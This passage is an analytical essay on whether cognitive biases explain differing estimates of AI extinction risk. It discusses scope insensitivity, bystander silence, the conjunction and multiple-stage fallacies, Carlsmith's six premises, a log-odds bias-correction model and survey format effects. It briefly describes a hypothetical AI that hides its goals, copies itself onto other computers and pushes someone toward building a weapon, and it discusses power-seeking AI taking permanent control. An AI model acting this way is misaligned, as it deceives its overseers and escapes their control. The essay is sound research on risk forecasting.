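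Skeptics can also point out that Wagenaar and Sagaria chose series that really were exponential. People disagree about whether growth in AI will continue, and extending every curve indefinitely means treating a force as unlimited, the habit Grace warns about. A tenfold increase in computing power is also not a tenfold increase in danger. Forecasters have tended to underestimate AI progress, but trouble with exponentials is only one possible reason.

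### Scope insensitivity

Migrating birds sometimes drown in oil ponds that they mistake for water. Researchers asked three groups of people how large a tax increase they would accept to cover the ponds with nets. Yudkowsky reports average answers of $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. A hundredfold increase in birds raised the average amount by only a tenth. The usual explanation is that people picture a single exhausted bird soaked in oil and respond to that image. They may also have a set amount in mind for "the environment" and offer it whatever they are asked.

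People can also be insensitive to scale when human lives are at stake. In another study, researchers raised the stated risk from chlorinated drinking water from 0.004 to 2.43 deaths a year per 1,000 people, a factor of about 600. The amount people would pay to avoid the risk rose only fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23.

Yudkowsky and Critch apply scope insensitivity to catastrophes but, like dread, it mainly affects how much people care about a risk. A 0.1% chance of eight billion deaths amounts to eight million expected deaths. A skeptic who is no more troubled by that than by a plane crash may well be neglecting scope, but their 0.1% estimate could still be right.

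The drinking water study is more relevant to the dispute because the researchers varied a probability. People who react so weakly to a 600-fold change might not feel much difference between 0.1% and 20%, a 200-fold change. But the result doesn't show whether they would dismiss both risks or be alarmed by both. Critch accepts that scope insensitivity can lead to overestimates as well as underestimates, but he concentrates on underestimates because those are the errors that could end in extinction.

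### Silence in groups

In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), Latane and Darley piped smoke into a room where students were filling out questionnaires and recorded whether anyone reported it.

| In the room | Smoke reported |
|---|---|
| One student | 75% |
| Three students | 38% of groups |
| One student and two actors who ignored the smoke | 10% |

If students in groups of three had each been as likely to report the smoke as students who were alone, someone would have reported it in 98% of the groups. The effect is large, but the samples were small. There were only eight groups of three, and the 10% is one student out of ten, according to the researchers, quoted in Weird Universe's *The Smoke-Filled Room*. The other nine stayed for the full six minutes while the room filled with smoke.

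Yudkowsky thinks people are reacting to AI the way the students in groups reacted to the smoke. In his account, those students worried less about fire than about looking foolish. Seeing smoke is a better reason to believe there is a fire than hearing an alarm, but the alarm gets people out of a building because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else does too, so leaving is no longer embarrassing. He argues that there will never be such an alarm for AGI, since people can explain away every sign that it is close. When the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, for instance, the main lesson was that chess was easier than it had seemed. He concludes that people who are waiting for a clear signal will wait until it's too late.

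Yudkowsky also describes a conference panel on which most of the famous AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. He concludes that most people who confidently call AGI distant aren't relying on any model of progress and are speaking partly to please an audience. His question is a good one to ask a forecaster, but the silence is weaker evidence than he thinks, because someone can have good reasons to expect a project to take decades without knowing which small steps will come first.

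In *Beyond fire alarms*, Grace (2021) accepts that the fear of looking scared makes people less cautious, but argues that fire alarms don't reliably free people from this fear and that people don't seem to need an alarm before they act. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, an alarm was ringing as well, and the participant surrounded by actors still stayed put. Concern about the ozone hole and about recombinant DNA began with a few worried people and grew as evidence came in, with no single moment that made worry respectable. On this view, embarrassment slows the response to AI risk without paralyzing it. A commenter on the essay replied that Yudkowsky would probably agree that such alarms are rare, and that their rarity is the problem.

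Grace invites readers to consider that embarrassment partly explains their relaxed attitude to soil loss, nanotechnology, spiders, and Democratic elites drinking the blood of children. The explanation fits all four equally well, so it is little evidence of how serious any one of them is. If people underreact to every possible danger, a skeptic should perhaps raise all of their estimates somewhat, but they still need evidence about AI to judge whether it is a more serious danger than spiders.

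Grace notes that Latané and Darley leaned toward a different explanation from Yudkowsky's for why the students stayed in their seats. They thought the students saw that the others were calm and decided there was no emergency. If embarrassment is the cause, people may keep accurate estimates to themselves, and an anonymous survey would recover them. But if people take each other's calm as evidence, their estimates will be too low even in an anonymous survey.

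The bystander effect doesn't hold in violent or dangerous emergencies, according to a review of many experiments cited in *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd*, and the presence of others can even make people more likely to step in. In security camera footage of public violence from three countries, somebody intervened in nine out of ten incidents. But a street fight is hard to mistake for anything else, while AI risk looks more ambiguous, at least to people who are undecided about it, like smoke from a vent that might be steam.

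Critch's experience is the most direct evidence that embarrassment kept people quiet about AI. He recalls that as late as 2018, getting academics to agree to any acknowledgment of extinction risk from AI was "like pulling teeth," because they were afraid of looking weird. This was a major reason he cut his academic job to about a day a week in 2022. But this is one person's recollection, and academics who thought the risk was negligible would also have resisted.

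By 2026, speaking up about AI risk was much easier. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio joined 400 scientists in an open letter calling for an international AI regulator (Nichols, 2026). If embarrassment lowered estimates of AI risk in 2018, it should lower them less now. Where concern has become the norm, the same pressure could keep doubters quiet.

### The people who build AI

The illusion of control is one of three effects on Critch's list that apply mainly to developers. It is the tendency to expect more success than the real odds allow. The psychologist Ellen Langer sold $1 lottery tickets to office workers in an experiment. Those who picked their own ticket wanted $8.67 on average to give it up, while those who were given one wanted $1.96. A later review covered 53 experiments on the effect. Critch fears that developers could build an AI system that humanity couldn't stop without noticing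 that they had done so. But nobody has any influence over a lottery, so people can only overestimate their control over it. Engineers do have some control over their systems, so they could also underestimate it.

Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course of action because of what one has already put in. Critch cites research that found software teams prone to it, and worries that a team with a powerful but unsafe design would keep trying to fix it instead of starting again. That would make an accident more likely, so a skeptic who ignored this tendency might underestimate the risk. But the tendency wouldn't bias the judgment of a skeptic with no stake in the design.

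The mere-exposure effect is people's tendency to like things more as they see them more often. A review of 208 experiments called it "robust and reliable." Developers who work with a system every day might grow fond of it and trust it too much. They also see it fail every day, which Yudkowsky lists among the reasons why researchers think AGI is far away. Familiarity could therefore make them complacent even if they never came to like the system.

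Motivated reasoning, which isn't on Critch's list, is probably the bias that concerned people bring up most, and Bengio has accused himself of it. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he describes reading a draft of *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's 2019 book about keeping control of AI. Bengio followed the arguments intellectually but kept feeling good about his work, "somehow looking the other way." He thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away. When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, he first looked for its failures. Within a month or two he was impressed, and he came to expect human-level AI in 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence.

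He thinks his view of himself had held him back. He had built a career and an identity on doing something useful for humanity, and it was painful to consider that his work might be destructive. People in that position find comfort in reassuring arguments. In the 2026 letter he says more bluntly that he was "believing what I needed to believe" so that he could keep doing work he loved.

This testimony is useful, since Bengio gained nothing obvious by condemning his own reasoning. But he is explaining a belief he has since given up, and in hindsight it's easy to see the arguments he once found convincing as excuses. His career and identity were also the same in early 2023 as in 2019, yet he revised his view within months of the evidence changing. An unbiased person surprised by ChatGPT might have done much the same.

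The same test should also apply to his later views. Bengio now runs LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to build safe AI, and the governments of Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work. His identity and his institution now depend on the danger being real. Bengio seems aware of this problem. In the earlier essay, he says that cognitive biases are most likely still affecting his thinking, and he asks people with strong positions on both sides, himself included, to examine the emotions behind their certainty.

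Developers have a more obvious financial reason to hold reassuring beliefs. Bengio argues that because the uncertainty about future risks is so large, a group of developers can easily convince themselves that they will find a good enough solution. He compares AI companies to fossil fuel and drug companies that put the public at risk because it was profitable. Researchers have measured how funding affects findings in medicine, but we can't use a comparison with oil or drug companies to estimate the size of the effect in AI. If the matching medians from industry and academia are evidence against the idea that companies exaggerate the risk, they are equally strong evidence against the idea that working for one makes people complacent.

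Pay and identity may also affect what people do more than what they believe. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, and the letter quotes his description of colleagues who keep their heads down and try to make their own work safe, "even if they think there's a decent chance" that things spiral out of control. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that key staff still at the company publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing toward catastrophe. Their salaries may influence these people, but haven't brought their estimates of the risk down to 0.1%.

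## Why can the biases on a list not simply be added up?

The concerned person's odds are about eight doublings higher than the skeptic's. The skeptic could explain away the whole gap by naming eight biases that had each doubled the concerned person's odds, and the concerned person could do the same by naming eight that had each halved the skeptic's. Psychologists have named so many biases that both could probably complete their lists quickly.

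Biases add up in log-odds only if each one shifts a judgment in a known direction, by a known amount, and independently of the others. The biases people bring up about AI risk rarely meet any of these conditions.

### Detailed stories

The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging two things together to be more probable than one of them. This is a mistake because whenever both happen, each one happens. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman called Linda, who is 31, outspoken and very bright, and who cared deeply about discrimination when she was a philosophy student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second answer.

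They found the same pattern in forecasts. In 1982 they asked 245 students, and 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, how likely various events were to happen in 1983. Most of the 115 were professional analysts. Some participants saw only an outcome, and others saw the outcome with a possible cause.

| Outcome (and added cause) | Who answered | Outcome alone | With the cause | Ratio of odds |
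|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood drowns over 1,000 people in North America (California earthquake) | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% | 1.4 |
| US and Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations (Russia invades Poland) | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% | 3.4 |
| US oil consumption falls 30% (oil prices rise dramatically) | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% | 1.6 |

A skeptic can easily apply this to AI. In a typical story of catastrophe, a company trains an AI system that hides its goals, copies itself onto other computers and talks somebody into building a weapon. Each detail makes the story less probable but may make it more convincing. In *Conjunction Fallacy*, Yudkowsky uses the same argument against predictions about the future in general, and invites readers to count the details that their favorite futurist tacks on.

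But a conflict between two estimates doesn't show which one is wrong. Tversky and Kahneman describe the earthquake as a reminder of how a flood could happen. Perhaps the students who didn't get the reminder forgot about earthquakes, so their 2.2% was too low. If so, a detailed story about AI might improve someone's estimate by showing them a route to catastrophe that they had overlooked. Tversky and Kahneman think scenarios are useful for stimulating the imagination, but highly misleading as the main way of assessing probabilities.

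They also say that scenarios make people overrate outcomes that need a series of likely steps, such as a plan's success, compared with outcomes that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as its failure. Which camp this helps depends on whose plan people have in mind. They will tend to overrate the chances of an AI takeover if they think of it as an AI's plan, and the chances of safe AI if they think of it as humanity's plan.

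### Multiplying the steps

Someone who has read about the Linda problem might try to avoid the same error by breaking a catastrophe into steps, giving each a probability, and multiplying. Six steps at 80% each give 0.8⁶, or 26%. This is a sensible way to remember that all six steps have to happen, but it can also make the estimate much too low.

Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* illustrates this with an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump about a 50% chance of passing each. By the following March, Trump had passed four. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 74%. The Alignment Forum's wiki entry, also called *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, points out that 2% may have been a reasonable estimate at the start,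 since Trump surprised many people. The more likely mistake was thinking that a candidate who had already passed four stages would still have only an even chance at the fifth.

Yudkowsky describes three errors in using this method. One is to forget that the probability of each step has to assume that all the earlier steps have happened. Suppose a coin has either two heads or two tails, and you don't know which. The chance of six heads in a row is 1 in 2, because if the first flip is heads, the rest will be too. Someone who multiplies six halves gets 1 in 64. Even people who know the rule find it hard to follow, because imagining a surprising success doesn't change their minds as much as seeing one would.

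People also overlook other routes to the outcome, so they treat steps as necessary when they aren't. And they avoid extreme probabilities. If six steps have an 80% chance of all happening, each step must have a probability of about 96%. Someone who thinks 96% sounds overconfident and writes down 80% for each step will get 26% overall, and their odds will be too low by a factor of eleven. Yudkowsky adds that a motivated skeptic will be tempted to list more steps. Anyone listing an opponent's biases faces the same temptation.

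His worst example was a blog post by Jeff Kaufman, which estimated the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that each of his probabilities assumed the earlier steps had succeeded, as a footnote had said. He saw only one realistic route to revival, so he had no alternatives to add. He also wasn't a motivated skeptic, because he had wanted cryonics to work and would have signed up if the estimate had been high enough. But he accepted that it's hard to imagine the earlier steps succeeding and update fully. His first version had also included so many "other" categories that together they gave a 75% chance of failure.

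One of Yudkowsky's defenders gave a good example of how hard the updating is. By Kaufman's numbers, the freezing and storage had only about a 3% chance of going well. If they did, that would be a big surprise, and one explanation would be that cryonics had become popular and successful, which would also make somebody more likely to develop the technology for revival. Kaufman would have had to think through such connections for about thirty steps to update correctly.

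Kaufman still thinks the method is good. Businesses use it to estimate what share of people will get through each step of a process, and he says it works much better for them than guessing the final figure. Yudkowsky had given only two examples of failure, which is not much evidence about a method that many people use, so Kaufman fairly asks for more cases, including successes.

### One estimate, suspected of both

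Carlsmith (2022) made the best-known step-by-step estimate of AI risk in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, assigning a probability to each of six premises, assuming the earlier ones were true. The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the same premises to a group of superforecasters, and Carlsmith published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

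| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build very capable AI systems that make plans and understand power | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| It is much harder to build safe ones than unsafe ones that look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some of them seek power and do at least $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
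| Humanity permanently loses control | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| **All six multiplied** | **5%** | **0.2%** |

Carlsmith acknowledges the problems with multiplying, and notes that his figure is a lower bound, since power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if one of his premises were false. But some events do need many steps, and he argues that using fewer premises, or guessing the final answer directly, can hide how many things have to be true.

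Carlsmith has a reason to think his 5% estimate is too low, because he reached it by multiplying probabilities. He also has a reason to think it is too high, because his whole picture feels to him like "a very specific way things could go," and he suspects that visions of that type are generally wrong. He doesn't say which reason is stronger. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10%, and Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, calls 5% "much too low."

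The superforecasters' answers contain a similar puzzle. When they estimated the probability of the whole argument directly, their median was 1%, five times the product of their medians for the six premises. Part of this difference may be an artifact of multiplying medians, which doesn't generally give the median of each person's own product. But Tversky and Kahneman report that earlier experiments found the same pattern, with people tending to give a conjunction a higher probability than the product of their own estimates for its parts.

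Tversky and Kahneman treat this as a tendency to overestimate conjunctions, so they would presumably trust the 0.2% more. Someone who accepts Yudkowsky's argument will suspect that the 0.2% is too low and trust the 1% more. Both would be explaining the same gap, and the rules of probability require only that the two numbers match.

Multiplying can go wrong in the other direction when the steps are alternatives. People concerned about AI often argue that it could cause a catastrophe in many different ways, and that humanity has to avoid all of them. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes how this reasoning can inflate the estimated risk. Suppose someone lists ten independent routes to catastrophe and gives each 5% because anything lower sounds overconfident. The chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the right figure for each was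 0.5%, the total should have been about 5%. The same reluctance to use extreme numbers can therefore lead people to greatly underestimate the risk when they list steps and greatly overestimate it when they list routes.

### Unpacking

The experimental evidence about lists of alternatives is better. In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler (1994) found that people give an event a higher probability when its description spells out, or "unpacks," some of the ways it could happen. For example, they rate death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" as more likely than death from "natural causes," although the two mean the same thing. Unpacking the alternative to an event makes people think the event itself is less likely.

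In their theory, each description of an event has a certain amount of support, which is roughly the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s stands for support. The judged odds are therefore just s(A) divided by s(B). Unpacking a description can increase its support, because it reminds people of possibilities or makes them more salient.

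Suppose that "AI causes a catastrophe" has a support of 1 for some reader, and "it doesn't" has a support of 9. The reader will put the chance of catastrophe at 10%. A concerned writer then unpacks the catastrophe into accidents, deliberate misuse and AI takeover, each with a support of 0.6. The total is 1.8, so the reader's answer rises to 17%. A skeptical writer could instead unpack the good outcome, by describing how AI progress might stall, governments might step in, or the technical problems might turn out to be easy. If that raises its support from 9 to 15, the reader's answer falls to 6%. Neither writer has told the reader anything false, and they may not have given any new evidence either.

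Unpacking affects experts as well. *Auditor Probability Judgments* describes an experiment in which experienced auditors from large international accounting firms judged how likely various possibilities about a client were. When the researchers replaced one hypothesis with four that together meant the same thing, the likelihood the auditors assigned to it more than doubled.

We can't conclude from this that the unpacked answer is too high, because people who hear only "natural causes" may be forgetting some of them. The theory also predicts that when there are only two possibilities, people's probabilities for them will add up to 100%, but Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, report experiments with totals above and below that. And these studies are about alternatives, any one of which would be enough to produce the outcome. They don't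 test whether listing steps that all have to happen makes people's estimates too low, as Yudkowsky's argument requires.

### Why laboratory numbers don't transfer

The auditors' result is specific to a particular task and group of people, so we can't assume that unpacking also doubles the concerned person's odds. If it did, we could correct for it by halving those odds, which would take their estimate from 20% to 11%.

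The size of the conjunction fallacy varied greatly even within Tversky and Kahneman's own paper. One problem asked students how many men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and how many were both over 55 and had had one. The second number can't be larger than the first, yet some students made it larger, and their share depended on how the researchers asked the question.

| Form of the question | Students who made the error |
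|---|---|
| Percentages | 65% |
| Percentages, after also estimating how many men were over 55 | 31% |
| Numbers out of 100 men | 25% |
| Numbers out of 100 men, after also estimating how many were over 55 | 11% |

The error rate also depended on who answered. When people rated the two statements about Linda on a scale, 82% of undergraduates made the error, compared with 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses. Yet this training made no difference when Linda's two statements were part of a longer list, and practicing physicians made the same kind of error 91% of the time on medical cases. So we can't assume that experts are less biased than students, or equally biased, without testing them on the question we care about.

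Tversky and Kahneman built their problems to produce errors, and they warn that the results aren't an unbiased estimate of how common such errors are. Most of the figures also show how many people made a mistake, not how far it shifted their estimates of the odds. Experiments on other biases measure dollars for a lottery ticket, days of delay on a thesis, or the percentage of rooms in which somebody reported smoke, and nobody knows how to convert any of these into log-odds of extinction.

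The participants in these studies mostly spent a few minutes on a question they would never think about again. The skeptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project had far longer. The extra time could have removed a bias that shows up in quick answers, but it could also have helped them find better excuses for what they already believed. A few researchers have measured how wording changes people's estimates of AI risk itself, and their results are a better guide than studies of the Linda problem.

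Even accurate estimates of each bias's size would be hard to combine, because many of the biases have the same cause. *A Perspective on Judgment and Choice*, Kahneman's review of his work with Tversky, explains framing effects and several other biases by how easily thoughts come to mind. Suppose someone has seen a film about a robot uprising and can't stop thinking about it. A critic could say that this person is using the availability heuristic, committing the conjunction fallacy because the story is detailed, and letting dread affect their judgment. If these were three separate biases and each had doubled the person's odds, correcting for them would lower an estimate of 20% to 3%. If they are three names for a single effect of the film, which doubled the odds only once, the corrected estimate is 11%.

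A reader may also correct for the same bias twice. Carlsmith says the people he talks to most about AI are heavily selected for being concerned about it, and that he has tried to "hazily incorporate" this into his probabilities. A reader who lowers Carlsmith's 5% estimate because of his social circle may be repeating a correction Carlsmith has already made.

### Bias compared with evidence

In 2012, a LessWrong user called Dmytry argued that the size of a bias isn't what matters most. Dmytry had drawn a diagram of how a person could arrive at a belief about AI risk. Short paths led to the belief from things like innate fears, religion, politics, xenophobia and science fiction. The path from sound reasoning was long and ran through many questions that nobody could answer yet. Dmytry compared it to math homework, where the answer doesn't start to improve until you have done a lot of the work.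 On this argument, the influences on the short paths determine what a person believes until that person finishes the long one.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who was worried about AI, thought the idea had potential and asked for simpler examples. He also said that none of the biases, except perhaps fiction, applied to him. Another user found this hard to believe of anyone, so Dai went through the list. He wasn't especially afraid of AI. His parents were atheists, he was no longer very political, and he couldn't detect much xenophobia in himself. Wishful thinking would only make him worry less. He had put some time into the subject, but only after he started worrying.

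He had been worrying since at least 1997, and he acknowledged that Vernor Vinge's novels had affected him strongly. He liked to think he would have reacted the same way to a dry academic paper, but he wasn't sure how to check this, or whether not reacting would have been more rational.

Dmytry disputed some of these answers, but his argument didn't depend on being right about them. It was about how large the biases were compared with the usable evidence, not their "absolute values." If hardly any evidence was getting through, he argued, even small remaining biases "could win the battle."

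This is a better argument than the list of biases it came with, and Dai's reply doesn't answer it. You could show that each of your biases is small and still have a belief that consists mostly of bias. But the argument applies just as well to someone who puts the risk at 0.1%. If the long path is unfinished, the skeptic hasn't finished it either, and Dmytry agreed that some of the biases, including fiction, could push either way. The argument also depends on how much usable evidence there is about AI, which has nothing to do with Dai. There was much less evidence in 2012, when nobody could run experiments on systems like today's.

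### A model in log-odds

Dmytry's comparison is easier to work with as a formula. Suppose someone reports an estimate of AI risk, and write it in log-odds as

r = θ + b + e

Here r is the report, θ is the value the person reporting would have reached by weighing the evidence correctly, b is the bias, and e is noise with mean zero and variance σ². A reader wants to work out θ from r. Before hearing the report, the reader has a starting belief about θ, called a prior, with mean m and variance s². The reader expects the bias to have mean μ and variance τ².

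The reader first subtracts the expected bias. This leaves r − μ, which measures θ with an error whose variance is τ² + σ². The reader then averages this with the prior, giving more weight to whichever has the smaller variance. The result is

corrected estimate = m + w(r − μ − m), where w = s² / (s² + τ² + σ²)

The weight w is how far the reader moves from the prior toward the report, after allowing for the expected bias. It ranges from 0, where they ignore the report, to 1, where they adopt it. Because w depends on how s² compares with the two sources of error, Dmytry was right that only relative size matters for a bias of unknown size and direction, but the reader can subtract a bias of known size.

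Suppose a reader has a prior of 1% and hears the concerned person say 20%. Let s² be 4, so the reader thinks there is about a two-thirds chance that the correct value is between 0.14% and 7%. Let σ² be 1, so noise typically changes the odds by a factor of up to 2.7.

| What the reader believes about the bias | μ | τ² | w | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is none | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 11.6% |
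| It tripled the odds | 1.10 | 0 | 0.8 | 5.2% |
| It cut the odds to a third | −1.10 | 0 | 0.8 | 24% |
| Its direction is unknown | 0 | 5 | 0.4 | 3.5% |

Even with no bias, the reader doesn't accept the full 20%, because of the noise and because they started at 1%. If the reader knows that a bias tripled the concerned person's odds, correcting for it lowers the reader's own odds by a factor of 2.4 rather than three, because the reader was moving only 80% of the way toward that person's estimate.

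In the last row, the bias is as likely to have lowered the report as to have raised it, yet the reader's estimate falls further than it does for a bias known to have tripled the odds. This is because the reader trusts the report less and stays closer to the starting estimate of 1%. Given the skeptic's report of 0.1%, the same reader would say 0.16% with no bias and 0.4% with a bias of unknown direction. A vague suspicion of bias therefore lowers the reader's estimate after the concerned person's report and raises it after the skeptic's, only because the reader started between the two.

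The accusation of bias also makes the reader much less certain. In the model, the correct value has a 95% probability of being between 2.2% and 43% if there is no bias, and between 0.17% and 43% if there is a bias of unknown direction. Very low values have become plausible, while the high ones are still possible.

Most people who allege bias don't say how large it is. They say that people worried about AI are in love with the apocalypse, or that engineers can't see the danger in what they are paid to build. A reader can only respond by increasing τ² and moving back toward their prior, so the effect depends heavily on what that prior was. Here are three readers who hear the same report of 20%.

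| Reader's prior | Corrected estimate, no bias | Corrected estimate, bias of unknown direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7.7% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 11.6% | 3.5% |
| 10% | 17.5% | 13.3% |

The readers' estimates end up fairly close together when they trust the report, but when they suspect a bias, the highest is about fifteen times the lowest. Suspecting a bias sends each reader back to what they thought before, and the same films, lack of precedent and wish to look sensible shaped those beliefs too. A reader who started at 0.1% because they couldn't imagine an unprecedented disaster will take the suspicion of bias as support for that figure. Philosophers disagree about when the causes of a belief give us a reason to doubt it, but any answer should apply to the reader's prior belief as well as to the report.

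Asking more people doesn't help much if they share a bias. Suppose eleven concerned experts give an average estimate of 20%. Their noise is independent, but they all have the same unknown bias. Averaging divides the variance of the noise by eleven but leaves the variance of the bias, τ², at 5, so the corrected estimate rises only from 3.5% to 4.0%. If the experts had no bias, it would be 19%.

The model makes several assumptions, and some of them are doubtful:

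- The reader formed the prior without using the report or the evidence behind it. In practice, a reader has often heard the same arguments, and would be counting them twice.
- The bias multiplies the odds by the same factor whatever the correct value is. A habit of giving middling probabilities would break this assumption, because it raises low estimates and lowers high ones.
- The prior, the bias and the noise all follow normal distributions, the familiar bell curves, and are independent of one another. If extreme biases are more common than a bell curve allows, the reader should give less weight to a report that is very far from the prior.
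- The best single answer is the middle of the reader's range in log-odds. A reader who averages over the probabilities instead would say about 15% without a bias, and about 8% with a bias of unknown direction.

Nobody has measured any of the variances for AI risk either. The values here only show how the correction works, and the experiments on Linda give a skeptic no support for setting τ² to 50.

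Tversky and Kahneman would probably object to the first line of the model, because they doubted that people have a coherent set of beliefs distorted by some error. They suspected that "incoherence is more than skin deep." If they are right, there may be no single report to correct. The superforecasters gave Carlsmith's argument a probability of 1% when they judged it as a whole, but multiplying their answers about its parts gave 0.2%. A reader who wants to adjust for the superforecasters' biases first has to decide which of these numbers is r.

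## How much do wording and persuasion change estimates of AI risk?

The superforecasters' two answers to Carlsmith's argument differed by a factor of five. When the Forecasting Research Institute changed the format of a question about AI risk, the median answer from members of the public fell by a factor of about 600,000.

### Percentages or odds

The result comes from a side project of the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The tournament's 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology. For comparison, the institute also surveyed 912 college graduates from the public. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, says in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that the public's answers at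 first were so close to the participants' that he wondered whether there had been any point in asking the superforecasters and experts.

The researchers then surveyed the same people again in a new format. They listed about ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), being killed by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Participants then filled in the X in a "1 in X" chance of each catastrophe.

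| Human extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X," after the examples | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | −13.6 |
| Caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | −13.3 |

The concerned person and the skeptic are 5.5 apart on this scale, and the new format shifted the public's answers by more than twice that much. The examples contained no information about AI, so many people must have given incoherent answers.

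Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* disagreed about which format distorted the answers. One thought that percentages inflate them. The percentages we see in everyday life are mostly between 1 and 99, so a person who considers extinction possible but extremely unlikely writes 1% or 2%. The same person, thinking in odds, might write 1 in a million. Another commenter suspected that the examples of rare events had lowered the answers. The survey can't separate these effects because it changed the format and added the examples at the same time. The second commenter proposed testing them separately by giving one group examples of rare events as percentages (0.0003% for lightning) and another group examples of common events as odds (1 in 6 for a roll of a die).

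Some evidence supports each reading. In a later survey, the institute removed the rarest examples, and several participants chose the lowest number still on the list. Their "1 in 30 million" may have just meant "very unlikely". But people also use percentages loosely. Karger recalls a podcast on which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she had to be an optimist about the risk of extinction from AI and then put it at about 15%.

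People sometimes give tiny numbers even when asked for percentages, though. In the same percentage format, the public's median estimate of the chance of AI-caused extinction was 2% by 2100 but 0.001% by 2030.

Mammal species typically last around a million years, which gives a rough independent check on estimates of extinction from any cause. At that rate, a species has about a 1 in 13,000 chance of dying out in any 78 years, so 1 in 15 million would make humans over a thousand times safer than a typical mammal, even before counting nuclear weapons or AI. Humans are unusually numerous and widespread, but that seems unlikely to justify so large a difference, so the low answer looks too low. The comparison doesn't show that 5% is right, and it can't be used to estimate the risk from AI, which no earlier species faced.

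Some of the drop may also reflect unstable answers. Spencer Greenberg twice put the same question about extinction to more than 200 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and got medians of 1% and 0.00001%. Results also differ among surveys that ask only for percentages. Rethink Priorities found a median of around 15% among US respondents for extinction from AI by 2100, although the most common answer was about 1%. Researchers would have to ask some people the original question twice to find out how much of the drop came from the new format.

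In the model from the previous section, an effect like this makes τ², the variance of the bias, very large. If a reader thinks the public's percentage answer and its odds answer are equally likely to be the undistorted one, τ² is about 44. A reader who starts at 1%, with the same uncertainty and noise as before, then gives the public's answer a weight of 0.08 instead of 0.8, and ends up at about 0.6% whichever of the two answers they hear.

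As of September 2024 the institute had not tried the odds format on experts or superforecasters, so we can't assume that experts' answers are equally unstable. An employee of the institute guessed in the comments that the format would affect these groups less, because most experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The commenter who blamed percentages agreed, but pointed out that an effect much smaller than six orders of magnitude could still be large. If the odds format lowered experts' estimates by a factor of only 1,000, their median for AI-caused extinction would fall from 3% to about 1 in 30,000.

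The superforecasters' median estimate for AI-caused extinction by 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million, so they were willing to give very small percentages. This makes it less likely that their 0.38% estimate for 2100 just meant "almost impossible."

Karger's colleagues are testing formats on questions with known answers, such as how many people die from falling refrigerators. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some formats produce more accurate answers. Karger demonstrated the idea on Rodriguez, who guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After he mentioned the figure for lightning, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the correct answer of about 1 in 50,000. But lightning and bee stings are rare accidents with good statistics, and a format that helps people estimate those risks may not help them estimate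 the risk of extinction.

### When will machines outperform people?

Wording affects even the forecasts of AI researchers, who know far more about AI than the public does. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts, the research project that Grace leads, surveyed people who had published at top AI conferences. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* summarizes the newest survey as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought." The 2023 survey, with 2,778 respondents, shows in detail how much the answers depend on how the question is asked.

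The surveys ask in two ways when AI will reach a milestone. Half the respondents, chosen at random, see three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and say how many years it will take to reach each one. The others see three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away, and give a probability for each. Both formats ask for points on the same curve, so they should produce the same forecast. But *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the 2016 survey, found that the format affected the answers to every prediction question.

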